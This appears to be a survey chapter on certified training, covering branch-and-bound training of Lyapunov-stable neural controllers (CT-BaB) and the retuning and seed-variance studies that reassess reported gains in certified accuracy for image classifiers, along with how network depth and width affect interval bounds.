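Verifiers certify an image classifier one image at a time, and an image that fails only lowers the score. Other networks have to satisfy a property at every point of a large region. A network that steers a drone is one example, since no list of data points covers all the states the drone may reach, and one bad state can be enough for a crash. Certified training can help here too, but a single bound over the whole region is far too loose to train on. The remedy is to split the region while training, so that the network trains on a set of boxes that together cover it. (SABR also trains on small boxes, but it picks one box per image and leaves the rest of the region uncovered.)

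The most developed method of this kind is CT-BaB. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) introduced it for training controllers that must bring a system to rest at a target state.

### The stability condition

The system moves in discrete steps. From the current state x, the controller network picks an action, and the system's equations give the next state x′. Training produces the controller together with a second function V, the Lyapunov function, which acts like an energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else by construction. What remains to prove is that it falls at every step:

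V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x).

If κ is positive, V shrinks towards zero and the state converges to the target. With κ = 0.001, which the 2024 version uses for the smaller systems, V falls by at least 63% every thousand steps.

The condition need not hold everywhere. Let B be the box of states of interest. The guarantee covers only the states in B with V(x) < ρ, for a fixed threshold ρ, and this set is called the region of attraction. From any state in it, the next state must have a lower V and must stay inside B, which puts it in the region of attraction again, and so on for ever. Shi and colleagues combine these requirements into one function,

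g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), d(x)),

where d(x) adds up the violations: the amount by which V(x′) exceeds (1 − κ)·V(x), and the distances by which x′ lies outside B. If g(x) ≤ 0, then either x is outside the region of attraction or nothing is violated. The verifier has to prove g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in B.

The 2024 version sets κ to 0 for the quadrotor, the largest system. Taken literally, the inequality then allows V to stay constant. That keeps the drone inside the region, but V must strictly decrease for the drone to converge to the target.

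### Why one bound is too loose

A system with one state variable shows the problem. Let x lie in [−1, 1], let the controller apply the action −kx with a single trainable gain k, and let the next state be x′ = x − kx = (1 − k)x. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0, the condition holds for every k from 0 to 2.

Interval bounds over all of [−1, 1] treat V(x′) and V(x) as independent. V(x′) can be as large as |1 − k| and V(x) as small as 0, so the upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) is |1 − k|, which is positive for every gain except k = 1. Training on this bound would push the controller towards that one gain, even though a range of gains is fine.

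Smaller boxes allow a wider range of gains. On [0.5, 1] with k below 1, the bound is (1 − k) − 0.5, so the box passes if k ≥ 0.5. Cutting that box at 0.75 lowers the requirement to k ≥ 1/3. Training can therefore fix a failing box by changing the controller, or a cut can fix it by making the bound tight enough for the current controller to pass. A cut doesn't restrict the network, but it adds to the training set.

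Interval bounds never prove the condition next to the target. On [0, w] they give (1 − k)·w, which is positive for k below 1 however small w is. Linear bounds keep the correlation between x and x′ and give −kx, whose maximum on the box is 0, so they prove the condition there. But the slack in the condition is generally proportional to V, so it vanishes near the target, and boxes there are hard for any method. In the two-dimensional systems, Shi and colleagues found most of the cuts close to the target state or along a line where one coordinate equals its target value.

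### How CT-BaB trains

The procedure is as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid of boxes, which form the initial training set. In the experiments the grids have between 12,480 and 58,080 boxes.
2. For each box in a batch, compute a certified upper bound ḡ on g. IBP bounds the hidden layers, and linear bounds carry the result through the rest of the computation, including the system's equations.
3. Run a PGD attack inside the box to look for the worst violation, and call the point it finds x_adv.
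4. Update the controller and V together to reduce the loss.
5. Halve every box whose bound is still positive. For each coordinate in turn, compute the loss on the two halves, and keep the cut with the lowest total. The halves replace the old box in the training set.
6. After training, pass the final boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which cuts the unverified ones further.

The loss averages the following quantity over the boxes:

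max(0, ḡ + δ) + λ·max(0, g(x_adv) + δ),

where δ is a small margin. An attack can never find a value above a valid bound, so the second term is at most λ times the first. In the 2024 version λ is 10⁻⁴, which means that the certified bound makes up almost the entire loss.

A further term controls the size of the region of attraction. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by shrinking the region to almost nothing, much as IBP training can satisfy its loss with a classifier that always gives the same answer. The term is computed on random states from B. If too few of them have V below ρ, it penalises those whose V is too high.

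Step 5 resembles BaBSB, except that CT-BaB adds the losses of both halves instead of using only the worse half's loss, so verifying one half improves a cut's score even if the other half's loss doesn't fall. With six state variables, trying every coordinate requires computing only 12 bounds per box.

The boxes cover B whatever the weights are, but a box that passed under earlier weights may fail under later ones. The final proof must therefore be done after training, with the weights fixed. Exporting the boxes shortens this proof, since the verifier would otherwise start from B and rediscover cuts that training had already found. The published version, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), presents the method as a way to reduce the discrepancy between training and verification.

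### Results against counterexample-guided training

Earlier methods searched for states that violate the condition, trained on these counterexamples, and repeated this until they found none. Only then did they call a verifier. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same general idea to 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate one of their safety properties. Like adversarial training, this kind of loop does nothing to keep the bounds tight.

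The main baseline for CT-BaB is the counterexample-guided method from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024). A state-feedback controller receives the full state, while an output-feedback controller receives only sensor measurements. The table gives verification times and the volume of each region of attraction in the system's own units. The pendulum and path-tracking rows without a feedback label are the versions with a tight limit on the controller's torque.

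| System | Inputs | Baseline: time | Baseline: region | CT-BaB: time | With exported boxes | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 s | 187.2 | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 457.9 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 34 s | 10.53 | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 14.03 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.23 |
| 2D quadrotor, state feedback | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.39 |
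| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7·10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1·10⁻⁶ |

On the quadrotor with state feedback, verification time falls from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the region's volume is 16 times larger. With output feedback, the time falls from 8.9 to 0.8 hours, and the volume is 164 times larger. Volume grows quickly with dimension, so the first region is only about 1.6 times as wide in each of its six dimensions, and the second about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight. A larger region is harder to verify, so the drop in time, if anything, understates the gain.

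The two CT-BaB time columns separate the effect of the exported boxes from that of the training. With state feedback, training alone accounts for most of the gain, since the verifier needs only 144 seconds without the boxes. With output feedback, the verifier needs the boxes too, and had not finished after 12 hours without them.

It is harder to separate the effect of certified bounds from that of the cuts made during training, because the baseline has neither. On the pendulum with a looser torque limit, CT-BaB's training set grew only from 58,080 to 68,686 boxes, yet verification time without exported boxes fell from 33 to 12.4 seconds and the region more than doubled. This suggests that most of the improvement came from training on bounds over the initial grid. The same inference can't be made for the quadrotor, because its training set grew more than six hundredfold.

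Verification time also excludes training time, and CT-BaB moves much of the splitting into training. Training took 1.5 hours for the quadrotor with state feedback and 2.0 hours with output feedback. Shi and colleagues say that their training often takes longer than the baseline's, and they cite the output-feedback quadrotor as the case where CT-BaB has the lowest total time. For the small systems, saving half a minute of verification hardly justifies ten more minutes of training, though the larger region may still justify it.

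CT-BaB starts training from random weights, whereas counterexample-guided methods needed a starting point taken from a classical linear controller. It also produced a verified controller for a planar vertical take-off and landing problem (PVTOL), on which an earlier method stopped working once a bug in its code was fixed.

How reliably it does so is less clear. *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues, proposes a later method for continuous-time systems. Li and Zhang worked on both this method and CT-BaB. In the paper's comparison, CT-BaB had a success rate of 80% on the quadrotor but only 20% on the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pendulum. The single figures in the table above don't reflect such failures.

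### How much remains unverified after training

At the end of training, most boxes pass without being split again. The next table shows how the training sets grew and what was left over. Its last column gives the volume of the region of attraction divided by the volume of B.

| System | Inputs | Boxes at start | Boxes at end | Unverified after training | Region as share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
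| Pendulum | 2 | 58,080 | 2,286,676 | 0.09% | 79% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 40,400 | 1,325,095 | 0.4% | 39% |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 19,200 | 3,411,802 | 0.3% | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 12,480 | 3,795,905 | 0.05% | 8% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 46,336 | 18,977,973 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| 2D quadrotor, state feedback | 6 | 46,336 | 29,015,573 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 44,032 | 20,448,758 | 6.0% | 0.1% |

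The verifier then proved every remaining box in all of these systems, so the guarantees are complete, but this took a lot of computation. Both quadrotor runs ended with about 1.2 or 1.3 million unverified boxes. To finish the proofs, the verifier examined 154 million boxes with state feedback and 2.7 billion with output feedback, or about 120 and 2,200 per remaining box.

The last column shows that a system "verified on the whole region" may be guaranteed stable on only a small part of it. For the quadrotor with state feedback, g(x) ≤ 0 holds throughout B, but on 99% of B it holds only because those states are outside the region of attraction, so the guarantee of stability covers only the other 1%. Part of this is due to geometry, since even an ellipsoid that touches every face of a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it. The rest is presumably because it is hard to find a controller and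 a Lyapunov function that work, and can be proved to work, further from the target.

### ART and the ACAS Xu networks

Splitting input boxes during training predates CT-BaB. ART, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, refines input boxes while it trains a network to satisfy a safety property. Its main test case is ACAS Xu, whose properties suit the method because each applies to a fixed region with only five dimensions. If the bounds satisfy the property on every box at the end of training, they prove that the network satisfies it.

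*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) compares ART with a rival method on 45 ACAS Xu networks, of which 36 violated the safety constraints after ordinary training and nine were already safe. ART made all 45 safe, but mean accuracy fell by nearly six percentage points in both groups, to 94.4% for the originally unsafe networks and 94.3% for the others.

The nine safe networks lost accuracy even though they had no violation to repair, so certified training can evidently lower accuracy even when the input has few dimensions. Some of the loss may be unrelated to the bounds, because the original ACAS Xu training data is not available and retraining on substitute data could itself lower accuracy. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes a competitor to ART. CT-BaB's results include no comparable accuracy figure because its controllers have no correct labels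 to match, so they report the size of the region of attraction instead.

### Rotation and scaling of images

Images have thousands of pixels, but some changes to an image have only a few parameters. Rotation has one, the angle, and uniform scaling adds another. These two numbers determine every pixel of the changed image, so a verifier can split the ranges of angles and scales instead of the ranges of pixel values.

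Suppose the attacker may rotate an image by up to 10 degrees either way and scale it by up to 10% either way. A pixel 14 positions from the centre can move along an arc nearly five pixels long and over a range of up to 2.8 pixels in or out. An interval covering all its possible values will often span nearly the full range from black to white. Cutting each range into 20 pieces gives 400 boxes. Within one box, the same pixel moves by about a quarter of a pixel along the arc and 0.14 of a pixel in or out, so its value can change only slightly unless it sits on a sharp edge. A single cut of the angle range tightens the intervals of nearly all pixels.

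Certified training can use these boxes in the same way, but unlike in CT-BaB, each training image needs its own set of boxes because the property still concerns individual images. With 400 boxes for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, there would be 20 million boxes, about as many as in CT-BaB's largest training sets. Bounding a box takes far more computation for an image classifier than for a small controller, so a practical method would have to sample boxes or use a coarser division. The certificate would cover only rotation and scaling, so a certified network may still misclassify an image when single pixels change.

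### Whether training-time splitting can help with pixel perturbations

Shi and colleagues tested CT-BaB only on dynamical systems with at most eight inputs, and they name low dimension as its main limitation. Their networks are also tiny. In the 2024 version, every hidden layer of a controller has eight neurons, whereas CNN7 has more than ten million parameters. The results above are therefore not evidence about ℓ∞ perturbations of images, and the number of boxes that splitting might require there is discouraging. Even for the quadrotor, the final training set would have only enough boxes to cut each edge of the initial boxes into three if the cuts were uniform. CT-BaB can use so few boxes because it makes the cuts where they are needed, which does not help when thousands of pixels matter about equally.

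Better bounds can extend the method to somewhat harder problems. If the error of a bound shrinks like wᵖ on boxes of width w, a uniform grid in d dimensions needs a number of boxes proportional to 1/m^(d/p) to prove a margin m, which still grows exponentially with d. In six dimensions, a tenfold smaller margin takes a million times as many boxes with p = 1, as for interval bounds, but a thousand times as many with p = 2 and a hundred times as many with p = 3. Wei (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, takes this approach with a branch-and-bound verifier that uses bounds on the second and third derivatives of smooth networks, and tests it on six systems.

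Other certificates need much less splitting. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) verifies an entire box at once, with one check at each of 2ⁿ corners for n dimensions. That is 64 checks for six dimensions but more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) reaches more than 50 state variables by using a simple sign constraint that keeps the system inside a polytope. This guarantee is weaker, because a system can stay inside a polytope without settling at a target. Still, the result suggests that certified training of controllers can go well beyond eight dimensions when the proof does not depend on covering the region with small boxes.

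For image classifiers, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neuron states during training, as verifiers already do afterwards. A neuron's active and inactive cases together always cover every input, but each weight update changes which inputs belong to which case. A box that was hard in one epoch contains the same inputs in the next, but a hard combination of neuron states may by then describe different inputs or none at all. A training set of such combinations would probably need rebuilding as the network changes, which would remove much of the benefit of keeping one.

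## How far the reported gains survive equal tuning and repeated runs

Splitting during training has not yet helped with pixel perturbations, so the case for newer training methods for image classifiers rests on the gains that papers report for SABR, MTL-IBP and similar losses over plain IBP training. Many of these gains are about one percentage point, and better tuning, a stronger verifier or a lucky run could produce the same improvement. Two large studies have retrained the main methods under common conditions.

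### Why published figures are hard to compare

Training and certifying a network can take days, so authors usually copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. The copied and new results then come from experiments that differ in more than the training loss.

Published certified accuracies come from different kinds of verifier. In their comparison of published results, Kaulen and colleagues treat IBP training's 52.85% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as a result from incomplete verification, while SABR's published figure comes from a complete verifier. The same time limit can also allow different amounts of computation, depending on the hardware. Both studies described below allow 1,000 seconds per image, but one used RTX 2080 Ti and L4 graphics cards and the other used much faster H100s.

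Training code differs too, especially in batch normalisation. Some authors normalise with the mean and variance of unperturbed images, while De Palma and colleagues (2024) use those of attacked images when they compute IBP bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it is still unclear whether this choice matters.

Authors also tune for different goals. Some maximise certified accuracy and others maximise the sum of certified and natural accuracy, but most do not disclose their goal. Mao and colleagues also report that the published results are the best of three runs with different random seeds. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

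### Retuning every method in one code base

CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, removes most of these differences. For each dataset and radius, all six certified training methods use the same training schedule and random seed. IBP and CROWN-IBP then certify the images they can, and MN-BaB spends up to 1,000 seconds on each remaining image.

The benchmark also corrects two errors in older batch-normalisation code. When a batch was too large for memory, the older code processed it in parts and added up the gradients, normalising each part by its own statistics. It also ran the attack with running averages from earlier batches but computed the natural loss with the current batch's statistics, so the terms of the loss came from slightly different networks. CTBENCH computes the statistics once per step, from the unperturbed images of the whole batch, and uses them throughout. Training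 can then mix some natural loss into the robust loss, which Mao and colleagues found could raise both accuracies considerably at small radii.

They then tuned each method's settings by grid search, including the strength of an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights. They searched for a strength at which accuracy on the training and evaluation images roughly matched, because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

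The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent:

| Method | Natural, published → retuned | Certified, published → retuned |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 → 67.49 | 52.85 → 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 → 67.60 | 53.97 → 57.11 |
| SABR | 79.24 → 77.86 | 62.84 → 63.61 |
| TAPS | 75.09 → 74.44 | 61.56 → 61.27 |
| STAPS | 79.76 → 77.05 | 62.98 → 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 → 78.82 | 63.24 → 64.41 |

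The two oldest methods gain the most certified accuracy, just over three points each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrinks from 10.4 to 8.4 points, so about four fifths of it remains. On MNIST at 0.3, the same lead falls from 0.52 to 0.10 points, or ten images out of 10,000. Mao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly once the baselines get equal treatment. This fits the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 one.

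About half of IBP's gain at 2/255 comes from verification rather than training, since MN-BaB adds 1.77 points to the accuracy certified by IBP bounds alone on the retuned network. On MNIST at 0.3, most of the gain comes from tuning the settings. The published settings gave a certified accuracy of 93.18% in the new code, close to the published 93.10%, and tuning raised it to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues give this only as an example, because the new batch-normalisation code allows settings that nobody could try before, which makes the effects of the code and the tuning hard to separate.

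Every method except IBP also lost natural accuracy in the table. CTBENCH tunes for certified accuracy and treats any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. But settings such as SABR's box ratio or MTL-IBP's mixing weight can trade one accuracy for the other, so a one-point gain in certified accuracy with a three-point loss in natural accuracy may only reflect a different balance within the same trade-off.

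### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both natural and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's front consists of the networks that no other network of that method dominates. To find it, they run the following search for each method and benchmark:

1. Train ten networks with random settings. Measure their natural accuracy and the certified accuracy that fast incomplete verifiers can prove.
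2. Fit a statistical model to each accuracy. The model predicts the accuracy for settings not yet tried, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest improvement to the front, and update the models. Repeat until there are 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search three times with different seeds, for a total of 300 networks, and merge the results into one front.
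5. Remove near-duplicates, then certify the remaining networks with α,β-CROWN.

Step 3 measures improvement as an area. With natural accuracy on one axis and certified accuracy on the other, a network covers the rectangle of all results that it matches or beats. If the front so far is a single network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy, it covers an area of 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48. A new network with 70% natural and 65% certified accuracy would add a strip of 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.035. The search also uses minimum accuracies, such as 60% natural and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid wasting time on networks that are too inaccurate to be useful.

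Here are three networks from each front in that setting, with natural accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it:

| Method | Highest natural | Middle of the front | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |

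Of the four methods, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR is better at high natural accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a very small margin. The same two methods make up the front on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute, with modest differences between them. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP contribute, with very similar results.

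At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gains the most from the Pareto search. In earlier papers, the best method that trains on bounds alone had a certified accuracy 9.3 points lower than the best method that mixes in attacks. CTBENCH reduced this gap to 7.3 points, and the Pareto search reduces it to 3.7. Some of the latest reduction may come from a different version of CROWN-IBP. CTBENCH uses loss fusion, while Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because they got better results without it.

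### The settings that mattered

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in predicted accuracy each setting explains. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight κ on the natural loss was important in every case, although later work had mostly dropped this part of Gowal and colleagues' recipe. In the new IBP results at 2/255, κ starts at 0.98 for the network with the highest natural accuracy and at 0.26 for the one with the highest certified accuracy.

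As expected, the settings that mattered most consistently were the box ratio for SABR and the mixing weight α for MTL-IBP. The sizes of the training and attack regions also mattered. The SABR network in the middle of the front was trained with a radius about 1.5 times the test radius, an attack radius scaled up by a further factor of 2.85, and a box ratio of 0.012, compared with 0.1 in CTBENCH.

A much smaller search can find part of the same front. Kaulen and colleagues also took the published MTL-IBP settings of De Palma and colleagues and varied only α, over 20 values. Under fast verification, the full search did about as well as this smaller one at 8/255 and somewhat better at 2/255. The smaller search depends on already having good values for the other settings.

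Better code probably doesn't explain the improvements. When Kaulen and colleagues trained with published settings in their own library, IBP at 2/255 gave 53.21% certified accuracy under fast verification, compared with the published 52.85%, and MTL-IBP gave 50.09%, compared with 51.35%. Their library also keeps the older batch-normalisation conventions, yet they match or beat CTBENCH's results at 2/255, so CTBENCH's corrections cannot be essential for good results there.

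### Where the two studies disagree

The Pareto study finds that the better choice between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 depends on how much natural accuracy one wants. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP beats SABR on both natural and certified accuracy. But the Pareto study's SABR network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy dominates the MTL-IBP network at the high-natural end of the front. The Pareto search also found an MTL-IBP network with almost the same certified accuracy as CTBENCH's and a natural accuracy one point higher, so MTL-IBP need not give up as much natural accuracy as CTBENCH suggests.

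CTBENCH and the Pareto study disagree much more about SABR on TinyImageNet. CTBENCH reports 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy, while the Pareto study has a network with 42.10% and 27.42%. The ranges of the two searches probably explain much of the gap, since even a systematic grid search can leave a method badly undertuned if the grid excludes the best values. CTBENCH mostly kept the published box ratio and tried only larger values when a network was hard to certify, ending at 0.4 on TinyImageNet. The best networks in the Pareto study use 0.001 or 0.002.

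The Pareto study has the same problem elsewhere. Kaulen and colleagues intended their ranges to include all values from earlier work, but they capped SABR's box ratio at 0.5, and CTBENCH's best ratio on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.7. Their SABR network with the highest listed certified accuracy in that setting uses 0.5 and certifies 34.96% of images, compared with CTBENCH's 35.34%. On TinyImageNet, some of the best networks use the lower limit of the range, so even smaller values might do better.

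Using fast verifiers during the search could also put some methods at a disadvantage. At 8/255, fast and complete verification rank the networks on each front almost identically. At 2/255, the rank correlation for MTL-IBP is only 0.33 across ten networks. These correlations cover only networks that the search had already selected, so they are a weak test of whether it missed better ones. A search guided by fast bounds could easily miss networks whose robustness can be proved only with branch and bound, and mixed losses tend to produce such networks. If this happened, the true fronts of SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii are better than reported.

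### Tuning on the test images

Both studies tuned their settings on the same images they used for the final results, as is common in the field. This favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then evaluating the selected networks on the test set.

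At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated the others for all four methods. Kaulen and colleagues report the same for both radii in the main text, but write "almost always" for 8/255 in the appendix. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises.

A smaller training set is another possible reason for the gap. Holding out 20% of the data leaves 40,000 training images instead of 50,000, and a network trained on fewer images will usually be worse however its settings were chosen. Retraining the selected networks on all 50,000 images would remove this disadvantage, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say that they did so. The documentation of *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University software library behind the study, includes an example that tunes on a validation split, loads the saved weights of the selected network and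 tests them without retraining. This example comes from a later version and does not prove what happened in the experiments, but it makes retraining seem less likely.

A rough calculation suggests that the smaller training set could matter more than choosing networks by their test scores. Suppose two networks have the same true certified accuracy but their results differ on 10% of images. The difference between their scores on 10,000 test images then has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Picking the best of many nearly equal networks might inflate the result by a few tenths of a point, and perhaps more if training is noisy. Training on a fifth less data could plausibly lower certified accuracy by more than that. The experiment gives good reason to stop tuning on the test set, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from that tuning.

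Tuning on the test images should bias comparisons between methods less than it biases the absolute figures, because every method is tuned on the same images with the same number of trials.

### How long to let the verifier run

Certifying the networks on the MTL-IBP front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The search that produced the front took only 237. They therefore tested what happens to the fronts with shorter limits:

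| Front | Limit in seconds | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 1,000 → 100 | 1,311 → 208 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 1,000 → 100 | 1,585 → 227 |
| TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP | 1,000 → 250 | 208 → 119 |
| TinyImageNet, SABR | 1,000 → 250 | 888 → 445 |

According to the main text, the shorter limits leave the fronts unchanged. The claim in the appendix is slightly weaker: 100 seconds are enough to recover most of the networks on the CIFAR-10 fronts. The shorter limits cut total time on CIFAR-10 by a factor of six to seven, below the factor of more than ten claimed in the paper. Total time falls by a smaller factor than the limit does because verification of many images finishes well before the original limit.

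Networks can be compared fairly only if they all get the same time limit, but the shorter limit is usually enough to tell which network is better. To save computation, Kaulen and colleagues recommend shortening the time limit before shortening the search. Half of the search budget often gives a good approximation, but the second half still enlarged SABR's area on TinyImageNet by about 9% and CROWN-IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 4%.

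### Variation between random seeds

Two networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds will differ, because the seed determines their initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026) argue in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that the resulting variation in certified robustness is large enough to cast doubt on most published gains. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect ground frost in photographs of Mars. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each network on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

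| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified, % | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The natural accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the spread in certified accuracy with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP, COLT and SABR. None of the 11 gives confidence intervals. The improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the largest standard deviation on either dataset.

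The comparison is misleading for these methods because Le and Cao trained all their networks in the ordinary way, which does nothing to keep verifier bounds tight. The radii are also tiny. On MNIST, 0.007 is less than a fortieth of the usual 0.3. The average share of certified images falls by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, so a spread of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius at which proofs start to fail. A modest variation in how easy the networks are to verify therefore produces a large spread at one fixed radius.

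Differences in training length may add to the spread. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost, so the networks may have trained for different numbers of epochs.

The small number of images matters more for the Mars data. If every image had the same independent chance of success, equal to the average success rate, chance would give a standard deviation of four to five percentage points on 100 images. Most of the Mars standard deviations are only slightly higher. Le and Cao split the images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the networks really do differ. On Mars frost it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, so choosing the best seed on one set of images may bring little benefit on another.

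Certified training gives much more stable results. Mao and colleagues trained each of their six methods three times in each of the five benchmark settings and evaluated on full test sets. The standard deviations of certified accuracy lie between 0.03 and 0.68 points. For MTL-IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.21 points, less than a hundredth of Le and Cao's largest value, although the radius is more than 40 times larger. Repeated runs in the distillation experiments of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues show similarly small spreads.

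MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 holds across repeated runs. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% and IBP averages 55.32%, a gap more than ten times the larger of the two standard deviations. On MNIST at 0.3, both methods average 93.82%, so the remaining lead of 0.10 points disappears.

Repeated runs also show that tuning picks out some lucky results. In 23 of 30 cases, the certified accuracy in CTBENCH's main table is higher than the average over three seeds. The largest difference is 0.67 points, for IBP at 2/255. During tuning for that case, certified accuracy was 55.45% without an L1 penalty, 55.99% with a weight of 10⁻⁶ and 55.01% with twice that weight. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.68 points, so the peak at 10⁻⁶ may be due to chance.

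Many but not all of the improvements over published results remain when results are averaged over repeated runs. Mao and colleagues say most exceed three standard deviations, but for certified accuracy 15 of the 30 do, and 12 of these come from IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR. The test is fairly strict because it compares an average with a published figure that is usually the best of three runs.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds. When they averaged the results, some networks dominated others, so the averages no longer formed a front. They count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. By that standard, the highest certified accuracies of SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, 64.49% and 64.61%, do not differ significantly, while CROWN-IBP's deficit of 3.7 points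 is well above the threshold.

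## How the gains carry over to other architectures

Both large retuning studies use CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard for evaluating certified training. MTL-IBP's eight-point lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was therefore measured on only one network. Researchers usually keep the same architecture when they move to a new dataset. For ImageNet64, De Palma only widened CNN7's last hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 neurons. Researchers have also chosen schedules and default settings by how well they work on CNN7, so part of a method's lead could come from settings that happen to suit that network.

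Tests on other networks are few, and most of them cover only two or three training methods.

### Why depth hurts interval bounds more than width

In a network of two linear layers with d hidden neurons between them, each input reaches each output along d paths. At random initialisation, the products of the weights along these paths have random signs and mostly cancel, so the size of their sum grows like √d. IBP adds their absolute values, and that sum grows like d. Propagation tightness, the ratio of the exact width of the output interval to the width IBP computes, therefore shrinks like 1/√d.

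In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues extend this to deeper linear networks. The tightness for two layers is τ(d) ≈ √(π/(2d)), where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For L layers, it is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. With seven layers and d = 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Doubling the width lowers the limit by a factor of 2.8, while going from seven to 13 layers lowers it by a factor of about 5,700. ReLUs have little effect on tightness. About half of them are inactive at the start, which halves the number of paths and makes the bounds of a wide two-layer network tighter by a factor of about √2.

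Training has to make up for these loose initial bounds, and the deeper the network, the more it has to restrict the weights. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and measured the share of training images that IBP certifies. This share peaked at seven layers and then dropped. The tightness of the bounds fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again, which they interpret as stronger regularisation in the deeper networks.

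This agrees with the popularity of CNN7, but the experiment covers only IBP training and IBP certification, on training images. Mixed losses restrict the weights less and leave much of the proof to branch and bound, so their best depth could differ. The peak may also partly reflect training settings that earlier work had tuned on seven-layer networks.

### Why width helps, and by how much

Narrow layers can widen boxes even when they lose no information about the inputs. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates but lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A linear layer with only k neurons can compress these inputs so that the next layer restores them exactly. For a random subspace and large d, however, Mao and colleagues show that the exact output box is about √(2k/π) times as wide as the input box, and IBP's box is about 2k/π times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. A layer with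 d neurons can avoid this widening by passing every coordinate through unchanged.

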